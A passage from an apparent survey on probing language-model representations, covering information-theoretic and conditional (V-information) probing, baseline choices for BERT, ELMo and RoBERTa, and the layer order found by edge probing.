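Across the eleven languages, BERT removed between 4% (Turkish) and 55% (English) of the uncertainty that fastText left on dependency labels. The reduction was close to half only in English and Korean (47%), and it was 32% in Indonesian and Urdu. One possible reason for the differences is that Finnish, Turkish, Basque and Tamil mark many grammatical relations with word endings, so the word form already contains information that English expresses through word order. Korean does not fit this explanation, since it also marks these relations on the noun. Multilingual BERT may also be better in some languages than in others, and the design cannot separate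 the two effects.

### Why fastText beats one-hot vectors

In every language and on both tasks, fastText vectors left less uncertainty about the label than one-hot vectors did, even though in theory they contain no more information about it. The fastText vectors did better because they help a probe with rare and unseen words.

The gap between fastText and one-hot vectors is largest where annotated text is scarce or words have many forms. In Tamil, with about 6,300 training tokens, one-hot vectors gave 64% accuracy on part of speech and fastText 89%. Finnish has much more training data, but a noun can have dozens of forms, and the scores were 82% and 96%. Even in Czech, with over a million training tokens, one-hot vectors scored 91% and fastText 98%.

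One-hot probes predicted part of speech no more accurately than a lookup table in English, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) used a dictionary built from the training labels in *Pareto Probing* and got 86% right in English, 87% in Finnish and 83% in Turkish. The one-hot probes in the eleven-language study got 85%, 82% and 79% right in the same languages.

FastText has two advantages over such a table. It learns from large amounts of unannotated text, and it builds a word's vector partly from short sequences of letters, so words with the same ending have similar vectors. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026), a linear classifier sorted Polish words into 14 parts of speech with 95% accuracy from fastText vectors and 79% from word2vec vectors, which do not use spelling. Always guessing the most common class would have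 scored about 22%. The two tests used different numbers of words (7,997 and 5,936), so spelling may not explain the whole difference.

In heavily inflected languages, fastText is a strong baseline because the word form reveals much of the grammar. Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how ambiguous each word type is, using the label counts in the annotated texts. They found 0.26 bits of uncertainty per token for part of speech in English, but only 0.08 in Turkish and 0.06 in Finnish and Czech. These estimates are too low, because a word that occurs only once always looks unambiguous. Still, they suggest that context can add very little in the languages where BERT failed to beat fastText. Most of the 0.19 bits that fastText leaves unexplained in Finnish may be uncertainty about rare words, which better word vectors could also reduce.

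The same estimates show how a weak baseline inflates the gain. In Czech, the word types leave about 0.06 bits of uncertainty by this estimate, and context can't resolve more than that. Yet the gain over one-hot vectors is 0.25 bits, compared with 0.02 over fastText. Most of the 0.25 bits therefore probably comes from the one-hot probe's failure to learn words it could in principle have learned.

### Gains below zero

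The estimated gain on part of speech was below zero in six languages: Basque, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil, Telugu and Turkish. In Telugu the difference was too small to matter. A true gain can never be negative. According to the data-processing inequality, a rule of information theory, nothing computed from a variable can contain more information about the label than the variable itself:

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

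The control function computes its output from BERT's vector, so the word vector can't be more informative than BERT's.

The negative results come from the probes. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true uncertainty by that probe's KL divergence, so

estimated gain = true gain + KL_word − KL_BERT,

where KL_word is the shortfall of the probe on word vectors and KL_BERT that of the probe on BERT's vectors. In Turkish the estimate was −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe must have fallen short of its ideal by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did, apart from sampling noise.

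The same equation applies to positive estimates. An estimated gain of 0.16 bits in English could be too high or too low, depending on which probe came closer to its ideal. Choosing the best of 50 probes reduces both shortfalls but doesn't make them equal. Using the best available probe, as recommended, therefore gives a lower limit on the information in one kind of vector, but the difference between two such limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true gain.

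The shortfall is likely to be larger with BERT. Its vectors have 768 numbers and standard fastText vectors have 300, so a probe has more parameters to fit on the same labels. The word may also be harder to recover from BERT's output. Li and Subramani found that the accuracy of linear probes for a word's base form fell most sharply in Turkish, from 95% in the early layers to 25% in the deepest, averaged over several models. They did not test multilingual BERT, and predicting a base form requires choosing among very many classes. But if multilingual BERT behaves similarly, a probe on its last layer would have difficulty recovering the word, which matters in Turkish because the word form alone nearly determines the part of speech.

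### The argument that a perfect probe measures only the language

Pimentel and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from the data-processing inequality. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences. It is then possible, in principle, to work backwards from the vectors to the sentence S. Let BERT⁻¹ be the function that does this. Applying the inequality twice gives

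I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. BERT can't add information because it computes the vectors from the sentence, and no information is lost because the sentence can be recovered from them.

The same reasoning applies to a single token if its vector also identifies the sentence and the token's place in it. With perfect probes, and a control function that gives every word type a different vector, the gain then becomes

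G = I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W),

where W is the word type. This is the amount that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, and BERT no longer appears in the formula. In the invented corpus it is the 0.28 bits that the sentence contributes by settling whether "love" is a noun or a verb. Every model that keeps different sentences apart would have exactly this gain. Pimentel and colleagues therefore called the search for syntax in contextual vectors nonsensical under their own definition, because the answer is available before anyone trains a probe.

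The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions that different sentences always have different vectors and that the probe is perfect.

### Do different sentences have different vectors?

The first assumption was plausible but unproven when Pimentel and colleagues made it. In 2025, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues) proved a version of it for decoder-only Transformers, which, like GPT-2, read from left to right. If such a model has smooth components and is randomly initialised, the probability that two different texts have the same final-token vector is zero, and it remains zero after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

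They also compared the last-token vectors that trained models produced for every pair among 100,000 texts, about five billion comparisons per model, and found no two that were the same. The threshold for counting two vectors as identical was a distance of one millionth, and the closest pair in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no identical vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of identical vectors, mostly in the deeper layers. Vectors also tended to be less clearly separated in longer texts.

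Neither study covers BERT, whose vectors depend on the words on both sides. In a left-to-right model, a word's vector doesn't depend on the words that follow it. The vector for "love" at the start of "love is blind" would be the same if the sentence continued differently, so it can't identify the whole sentence. A perfect probe on "love" would measure only what the preceding text adds to the word, which is nothing when the word is the first in the text.

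The proof also strengthens the argument against using mutual information to compare models, because it applies to networks with random weights as well as trained ones. The final token of a suitable untrained Transformer contains, in this sense, all the information in the text. A perfect probe would therefore find the same gain there as in a fully trained model, so mutual information cannot be used to detect anything the model learned.

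### Is the probe ever perfect?

The negative gains show that no real probe comes close to satisfying the second assumption. Recovering a sentence from its vectors can take a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues did it with an algorithm that tries possible words and runs the language model on them until the vectors match. Given the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2, the algorithm recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. A probe with a few layers has no access to the language model and has to learn whatever it does from labelled examples.

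Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, made the role of the probe explicit by rearranging the cross-entropy equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

A low cross-entropy can mean that the vectors are informative or that the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction, and Pimentel and colleagues later rejected it, even though it follows from their own framework.

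Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation requires the control vector to contain no information about the label, but the fastText and one-hot vectors in the eleven-language study do contain such information because they identify the word. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise limits the equivalence to idealised randomisation. The experimental support is also weak, with a rank correlation between the two criteria of only 0.09 to 0.16 over more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz considered this high because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within a single criterion gave equally low correlations.

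Another reply to the whole argument is that probing should measure usable information (what a chosen family of probes can extract) rather than mutual information.

### Harder tasks or less data

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make information easier to extract without adding any, and called for a precise measure of this. Two follow-up studies, each with some of the same researchers, took different approaches.

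*Pareto Probing* evaluated probes on both accuracy and complexity. Neither measure is enough alone, because the argument about perfect probes applies to the most accurate probe, and the simplest probes can do little more than identify the word. Among very simple linear probes, one-hot vectors gave the best part-of-speech accuracy in all five languages tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors together outperformed BERT at every level of complexity.

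Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blamed the tasks and proposed full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe must find each word's head. They used a parser without its usual layer for processing context, so any information about the sentence had to come from the vectors. They trained many versions, plotted accuracy against the ability to memorise shuffled labels, and measured the area under the curve of the best ones. BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40. BERT also led in Finnish (0.51 to 0.38), Basque (0.45 to 0.35) and Turkish (0.39 to 0.35), but not in Marathi (0.25 to 0.27). The wider gap fits the earlier finding that word vectors are much worse at finding heads than at naming relations.

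Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, kept the original tasks and varied the amount of training data. They replaced mutual information with a quantity that depends on the N labelled examples d_N that the probe has seen:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies. The first is for a predictor that knows only how common each label was in the N examples, and the second is for a probe that also receives the vector. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to this quantity, so processing a sentence can make it more informative. The value is negative when the vector makes predictions worse. With unlimited data and a suitable probe, it approaches ordinary mutual information, and the original argument applies again.

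They trained probes on anything from one example to a full treebank, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For part of speech, probes using a fixed random vector for each word type learned much more slowly than those using fastText, but came close to them with enough data, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this, since both kinds of vector identify the word. Multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText in Basque, Marathi and Turkish, so the earlier part-of-speech result largely held up.

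On English dependency labels, BERT and two related models gave negative values when the probe had very few examples, while fastText was already useful. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, because a probe with hundreds of inputs can fit a handful of labels by chance. With more data, the contextual vectors overtook fastText, and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT trained on English, was the most informative. Pimentel and Cotterell also withdrew the claim that part-of-speech tagging is too easy for probing, since the curves differed clearly when labelled data was scarce.

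## Conditional probing: measuring what a layer adds to the word embedding

Most of the studies so far measured what context adds by training one probe on word vectors and another on contextual vectors, then comparing the scores. This comparison can mislead when a layer contains useful information about the sentence but makes the word itself hard to recover. Hewitt and Liang found a likely case in ELMo's two contextual layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, and several earlier studies had also found higher accuracy from the first.

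The first layer's higher probing accuracy could mean that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe may instead be relying on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and may be easier to recover from the first layer, since that layer is closer to the input. They tested this with control tasks, which assign a random label to each word type.

| Vectors | Part of speech, linear | Random labels, linear | Part of speech, MLP | Random labels, MLP |
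|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 97.0% | 88.2% |

The linear probe's accuracy falls by 6.0 points on the control task's random labels from the first layer to the second, but by only 0.6 on part of speech. The second layer is hardly better for tagging than an untrained network that mixes ELMo's input vectors at random. But word identity is much harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there probably gets more of its accuracy from something ELMo learned. The control task cannot show how much, because it measures only how well a probe memorises words.

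The same problem affects layer comparisons in newer models. In the models Li and Subramani tested, a word's base form is harder to recover from deeper layers, but linear probes identify English inflections, such as plural or past tense, with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer.

### How subtraction can fail

The invented corpus shows an extreme version of the problem. Suppose again that its ten test tokens are the whole language, so that only "love" (a verb twice and a noun once) is ambiguous. Suppose also that a layer represents each token with a single number, 1 where "love" is a noun and 0 for the other nine tokens. The layer identifies the one token that the best word-only predictor gets wrong and contains no other information.

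| Input to an ideal probe | Correct tags | Uncertainty left about the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Word type | 9 of 10 | 0.28 bits |
| The layer's number | 5 of 10 | 1.65 bits |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 0 bits |

A probe given both the word embedding and the layer gets every tag right. The layer adds one correct token and 0.28 bits to the embedding alone, which is everything the sentence can contribute here. Subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's score instead makes the layer look four tokens, or about 1.4 bits, worse than the embedding.

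The gain that Pimentel and colleagues calculated by subtraction avoids this problem in theory, because a perfect probe could recover the word from BERT's vector, though not from a 0 or a 1. A real layer falls between these cases because it contains the word, but a simple probe may recover it only in part.

### Two inputs and two probes

Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing as a solution. Let B be the baseline vector for a token, such as its layer-zero vector, and let φ(X) be the token's vector in the layer under study. The method has three steps:

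1. Join the two vectors end to end as [B; φ(X)] and train a probe on the result.
2. Join B to a vector of zeros as [B; 0] and train a second probe of the same kind.
3. Subtract the second probe's score from the first.

The result is

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's score on held-out data. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, and a probe on B alone would also work. Both probes have the word vector, so the layer needs to supply only what that vector lacks, and repeating the same information earns it nothing.

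The older method, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, calculates Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B). The conditional result differs from it by

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf(φ(X)),

which is how much the word vector adds to the layer. With ideal probes, this amount is never negative, because a probe with both vectors can ignore one of them. Subtraction can therefore understate what a layer adds but not overstate it. A clearly positive result is good evidence that the layer adds something, while a result near or below zero settles nothing.

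The older method therefore still works when the effect is large. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) used separate probes on a contextual layer and the embedding layer of Qwen3.8 27B to predict which words a speaker emphasised. The embedding probe reached 62.9% accuracy, close to that of a rule that gives each word its majority label, and the contextual probe did better. Apart from errors in training, conditioning on the embedding could only have increased that lead.

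### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues based their method on V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced to measure how much a limited observer can learn from data. The V stands for a predictive family, which is the set of functions the observer may use. In probing, it might be the set of all linear probes. The V-entropy of a label Y given a vector R is

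H_V(Y | R) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[r](y)],

where f[r](y) is the probability that the probe f assigns to the correct label y when its input is r. In words, V-entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach. V-information is the resulting reduction in uncertainty, and conditional V-information is the reduction for a probe that already has B:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

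I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

Conditional probing estimates the last quantity if the score is negative cross-entropy. Training searches for the best probe in the family, and the held-out data give an estimate of that probe's average cross-entropy.

If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. The argument of Pimentel and colleagues then applies, so any two encodings that preserve the whole sentence are equally informative. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this by giving every possible sentence its own whole number. The number has as much mutual information with a label as BERT's vectors do. But a linear probe can only make the score for each label rise or fall steadily as the number grows, which is useless if the numbering is arbitrary. With V restricted to linear probes, the number provides almost no information about the label,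 while BERT's vectors provide a lot.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but only the decrypted text is useful to an ordinary reader. Processing can therefore create usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing should not try to estimate mutual information.

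The probe family must satisfy optional ignorance, which means that a probe can always disregard an input. Linear probes and ordinary MLPs can do this by setting weights to zero. The best probe on both vectors therefore does at least as well as the best probe on B, so conditional V-information cannot be negative. An MLP whose first layer has frozen random weights would violate the condition, because that layer mixes the two vectors and the trainable weights cannot ignore just one of them.

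*Data Checklist* (2024) uses conditional V-information to test datasets rather than layers, by measuring how well a model can predict the labels beyond what a chosen attribute already reveals.

### ELMo's two layers again

Hewitt and colleagues then returned to ELMo with linear probes and five English tasks: part-of-speech tagging with 17 coarse tags, part-of-speech tagging with finer English tags, dependency labeling, named entity recognition and sentence sentiment. The dependency probe received only the word's own vector, whereas edge probing also supplied the head. The baseline was ELMo's input layer, and all results are in bits.

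| Task | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the input layer reduces the gap between the layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits on coarse tags, and from 0.04 to 0.01 bits on fine tags, which are closest to those in the original puzzle. These numbers are too small and too heavily rounded to support exact percentages, but much of the first layer's advantage evidently came from information about the word that the input layer also provides. Hewitt and Liang's explanation was therefore largely right for part of speech, although the first layer stays slightly ahead.

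The explanation works less well for dependency labels, where the gap falls only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. Most of the first layer's advantage on that task must involve information that a linear probe cannot get from the input layer.

### Twelve layers of RoBERTa

RoBERTa-base shows the pattern in more detail because it has twelve contextual layers. The table gives the gain over layer zero in bits, calculated from the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues published. In each cell, the first number comes from subtraction and the second from conditional probing.

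| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.191 / 0.194 | 0.219 / 0.226 | 0.207 / 0.227 | 0.175 / 0.219 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.186 / 0.191 | 0.212 / 0.219 | 0.200 / 0.220 | 0.162 / 0.213 |
| Dependency label | 0.641 / 0.703 | 0.841 / 0.873 | 0.835 / 0.868 | 0.722 / 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.175 / 0.181 | 0.224 / 0.227 | 0.223 / 0.220 | 0.200 / 0.206 |
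| Sentiment | −0.002 / 0.006 | 0.098 / 0.090 | 0.176 / 0.177 | 0.060 / 0.076 |

The gain on coarse part of speech, measured by subtraction, peaks at layer 4 and falls 20% by layer 12. The conditional gain falls only 3% over the same layers. RoBERTa's upper layers therefore keep nearly all the part-of-speech information that layer zero lacks, while information that layer zero already provides becomes harder for a linear probe to use.

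The difference between the two numbers in a cell is roughly what the word vector adds to that layer. For coarse tags, it grows from about 0.003 bits at layer 1 to 0.007 at layer 4, 0.020 at layer 8 and 0.044 at layer 12. It stays small, but at layer 12 it is a quarter of the gain measured by subtraction.

Accuracy shows the same pattern, but the differences are small enough that a reader comparing accuracy alone could easily miss it. A probe on layer zero tags 90.8% of words correctly. Adding layer zero to a probe on layer 4 raises accuracy from 97.6% to 97.7%, and adding it to a probe on layer 12 raises accuracy from 96.9% to 97.5%.

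On the other three tasks, conditioning hardly changes the shape of the curve. The gain on dependency labels falls by 10% from layer 4 to layer 12 with conditioning, compared with 14% with subtraction. For sentiment, both methods show almost no gain in the first two layers, a peak at layer 7 and a steep fall after it. The finding that information survives into deeper layers than researchers had thought therefore applies mainly to part of speech, where the word itself reveals much of the answer.

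### What a linear probe cannot combine

Conditional V-information depends on the chosen family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues chose not to recommend one and treated the choice as a hypothesis about how a model stores information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information.

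*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from outside language. Othello-GPT is a Transformer that learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's baseline recorded which player had placed each disc but ignored later flips. Linear probes predicted the state of each square, using one of two sets of labels and vectors from adjacent layers.

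| Labels | Baseline | Model's vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

The model's vector appears to add nothing to the baseline with the colour labels, but it adds 18 points with labels that describe the discs from the point of view of the player to move. The model contained the information about flips in both cases, and a nonlinear probe reached 89% even with the colour labels. A linear probe fails on the colour labels because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so finding a disc's colour requires combining whether it is "mine" with which colour is to move, in a way that a weighted sum cannot.

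The same difficulty could arise with words. Suppose a layer marks only whether a word has its less usual part of speech. For "love", usually a verb in the invented test sentences, the mark would mean noun, while for a word that is usually a noun it could mean verb. A linear probe on [B; φ(X)] adds label scores from the word to label scores from the layer, so the mark must shift the scores in the same direction for every word. Conditional probing with linear probes would therefore miss most of this information, although an MLP given both vectors could in principle learn that the mark's meaning depends on the word.

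*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) defines information that emerges only when two sources are combined as synergy. It separates synergy from redundant information, which both sources provide, and from unique information, which only one provides. For ordinary mutual information,

I(Y; φ(X) | B) = unique information in φ(X) + synergy.

The conditional gain can therefore exceed the information the layer provides alone. In the invented example, the layer's number provides 0.11 bits alone but adds 0.28 bits to what the word provides, so at least 0.17 of those bits require both the number and the word. The conditional gain is a reasonable measure of what a layer contributes to a system that also has the word, but a poor measure of how much someone could learn from the layer alone.

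### Larger inputs and imperfect training

In practice, a probe sometimes does worse with layer zero added than it does on the upper layer alone. On named entities, RoBERTa's layer 8 left 0.168 bits of uncertainty alone and 0.171 with layer zero added. On sentiment, layer 4 left 0.545 bits alone and 0.549 with layer zero. Similarly, the gain from ELMo's first layer on sentiment drops from 0.18 to 0.17 bits after conditioning.

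Judging from these reversals, training and limited test data cause errors of several thousandths of a bit or more. The change for part of speech at RoBERTa's last layer is about ten times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. But differences of 0.01 bits between ELMo's layers are too small to interpret with confidence.

Padding the baseline with zeros does not fully equalise the two probes, because the zeros have no effect on the predictions and the baseline probe therefore has only half as many inputs it can overfit. With little labelled data, this should bias the conditional gain downward. Xu and colleagues proved that the likely error of a V-information estimate shrinks with more examples and can be larger for more flexible families. V-information is therefore easier to estimate reliably with a small linear family, but such a family may miss complicated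 relationships.

Pimentel and Cotterell object that V-information does not depend on the amount of data, since its definition assumes the observer has the best probe in the family. With unlimited data, their measure approaches V-information if the family doesn't include the true probabilities. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of probing, because Hewitt and colleagues explicitly set aside how many examples a probe needs.

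### What the baseline leaves out

Conditioning on layer zero differs slightly from conditioning on the word. The control task at the start of this section showed that a linear probe on contextual vectors memorises word types imperfectly, and the same is probably true of a linear probe on input vectors. A Transformer layer also processes each position separately after mixing information between positions. This separate processing could make facts about the word easier for a probe to extract without using the rest of the sentence, and conditional probing would count the improvement as a contribution of the layer. Some of RoBERTa's gain of 0.19 bits at layer 1 may come from this processing.

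A stronger word baseline would reduce the problem. Researchers could condition on layer zero together with fastText vectors, for example, or on a one-hot vector for the word type. They could instead condition on the previous layer to measure what each layer adds to the one below it. Garg recommends choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of increasingly informative baselines when no single choice is obviously right.

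*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Li, Ma and Wang used the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the models' answers to cybersecurity questions were wrong. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer, the model's token probabilities and its agreement across repeated samples. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer receives a higher error score than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

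When the models had to recall an identifier for a security weakness or attack technique, the internal vectors added only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. For Qwen, the text of the identifier alone already reached 0.983, so there was little left to add. On multiple-choice questions, the vectors added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response, so about a third of that apparent gain was available in text that the first baseline had left out.

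Li and colleagues also avoided joining long vectors. They trained a separate predictor on each source and combined the predictors' scores, so the internal vectors added only one number to the final model. This makes the final step much less likely to overfit, but leaves it little opportunity to use information that depends on both sources jointly.

### How much there was to add

A conditional gain also depends on how much information the sentence could have added. Garg demonstrated this with small Transformers that estimated an overall effect from the results of several simulated studies. Garg used linear probes to predict the combined precision of the studies from the Transformers' vectors. The baseline contained only each study's reported sampling error, and the score was R², the share of variance explained.

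On data like the training data, the model's vectors added 0.58 to the baseline's R², while a linear probe on features of the full input could add 0.62. On data where sampling error was more important, the corresponding gains were 0.31 and 0.33. Relative to the limit set by the full-input probe, the model's vectors recovered about 95% of the available information in both cases, even though their gain in R² fell by almost half.

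Garg therefore suggests dividing the conditional gain by the distance from the baseline (the floor) to the best score possible from the full input (the ceiling):

(R² with both inputs − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

This has the same purpose as relative error reduction, except that the ceiling does not have to be a perfect score. The experiment is not a strong test of conditioning itself, because the baseline explained only 1% of the variance on the first kind of data and 9% on the second. The model's vectors could therefore lose very little by failing to preserve the baseline's information.

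The ceiling affects comparisons between tasks, but not comparisons between RoBERTa's layers on one task, because those layers share the same baseline and sentences. At its best layer, RoBERTa adds 0.87 bits on dependency labels, almost four times the 0.23 bits it adds on coarse part of speech. But layer zero leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty about dependency labels and only 0.34 about part of speech. If a perfect probe could remove all of that uncertainty, RoBERTa achieves 60% of the possible reduction on dependency labels and 68% on part of speech. On sentiment it achieves 29%, although some of the remaining uncertainty may come from sentences whose sentiment human readers would also dispute.

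## Layer-by-layer studies that start from the input layer

The conditional results for RoBERTa show how much information each layer contains beyond the word itself, but not where that information first appears. A Transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so most information carries over from one layer to the next. To find where a label becomes predictable, researchers have started at layer zero and measured the improvement in prediction one layer at a time.

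### Cumulative scores and the expected layer

Traditional language software works as a pipeline in which one program tags parts of speech, the next analyses the grammar, and later ones identify names, semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight of the edge probing tasks to test whether BERT's layers produce this information in the same order.

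They argued that a separate probe on each layer would not answer the question, because information about a word may be spread over several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up. They therefore trained cumulative probes. The probe P^(ℓ) receives a weighted sum of layer ℓ and every layer below it, and it learns the weights. P^(0) receives only the word-piece vectors, so it is a lexical baseline. The gain from layer ℓ is

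Δ^(ℓ) = Score(P^(ℓ)) − Score(P^(ℓ−1)),

where the score is F1. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} ℓ · Δ^(ℓ) / Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} Δ^(ℓ).

Both sums start at layer 1, which excludes the items that P^(0) gets right. They also exclude the items that the probe on all the layers still gets wrong. The result is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an item correctly, averaged over the items for which context makes the difference. This is approximate because F1 is not a simple count of items and some gains are negative. The last one or two layers in particular sometimes lowered the score, which Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute to overfitting.

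Suppose a model has three layers above the input layer, and its cumulative probes score 80 at the input layer, then 86, 89 and 90. The gains are 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 1.5. A task with scores of 50, 56, 59 and 60 has the same expected layer, even though its input-layer score is 30 points lower.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in the 12-layer BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth. For many tasks, the largest gains came in the first seven layers of BERT-large. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that shallow cues are enough for many items and that difficult ones are resolved only in later layers.

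They also looked at the weights the probe gave each layer when it had access to the whole model. These were highest much later, mostly in layers 9 to 20. The two results are compatible because a probe may be able to label most items by layer 7 even if the label is easiest to read in layer 12, after BERT has processed the sentence further.

### How leaving out layer zero shapes the order

The order would mean much less if the expected layer included layer zero. The top of the fraction would stay the same, because the layer-zero score is multiplied by 0, but the bottom would grow from the gain over the baseline to the full score. If S_0 is the baseline score and S_L the full score, then

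expected layer with layer zero included = expected layer × (S_L − S_0) / S_L.

The second factor is the share of the full score that context adds. The table lists this share, calculated from the original edge probing scores for BERT-large. The last column is calculated as if every task made its gains at the same depth, with an expected layer of 5.

| Task | Share of full score added by context | Expected layer with layer zero included |
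|---|---|---|
| Entities | 4.9% | 0.24 |
| Part of speech | 9.1% | 0.45 |
| Dependencies | 15.9% | 0.80 |
| Semantic roles | 17.1% | 0.86 |
| Coreference | 17.2% | 0.86 |
| Relation classification | 31.8% | 1.59 |

Apart from entities, the tasks appear in almost the pipeline order, even though the example builds no order into BERT. Words alone predict part of speech better than semantic roles, which alone would make part of speech look earlier. Leaving out layer zero removes this effect, so the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick found needs another explanation.

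It also means the order applies only to labels that word vectors get wrong. Since 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at layer zero, the early position of part of speech depends on at most 11% of the tags. For relation classification, the expected layer depends on a much larger share of the items.

Word vectors can still influence the order through the items that remain. Layer zero may narrow a word like "love" to two tags, and a single neighbouring word can then determine which is correct. Deciding whether two mentions refer to the same person often requires information from several parts of the sentence. Part of speech may therefore come first because it requires less context once the word is known, not because BERT needs the tags to compute anything else.

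An average can also hide large differences between items of the same task. If one task makes 80% of its gain at layer 1 and the rest at layer 12, its expected layer is 3.2. A task that makes all its gain at layer 4 has a later expected layer, although BERT finishes it eight layers sooner. Entity labelling comes close to the first pattern, with many items resolved at layer 1 and a long tail after that. Its expected layer is low, yet the study's summary of the pipeline places it after parsing. The gains for relation classification and proto-roles were spread over nearly all the layers.

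Some items counted as solved at layer zero are probably lucky guesses. In one sentence that Tenney, Das and Pavlick traced, the layer-zero probe correctly matched "him" with "the hurt man" and one "he" with another. The probes needed further layers to correctly classify the pairs that did not refer to the same person. A baseline that tends to match masculine expressions with each other would produce this pattern without resolving any references.

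Individual sentences also departed from the pipeline order. Tenney, Das and Pavlick traced probe predictions for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" through the layers of BERT-base. By layer 2 or 3, the probe had labelled "toronto" as the one affected by the action. Its entity type changed from a place to an organisation (the sports team) only between layers 3 and 7, so the semantic role came before the entity type. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network, the tag of "today" changed from common noun to proper noun between layers 3 and 5.

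They chose these sentences for their ambiguity, so the examples show that such reversals occur but not how often. Each prediction also comes from a separately trained probe, so a changed label may reflect a difference between the probes as well as between the layers.

The general order has some support outside English. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, though the layer weights had several peaks and valleys and no single layer contained all the information important for a task. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, were more sceptical. Their probe also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and they found regularities stronger than those related to depth. They concluded that layer depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

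### The previous layer as a baseline

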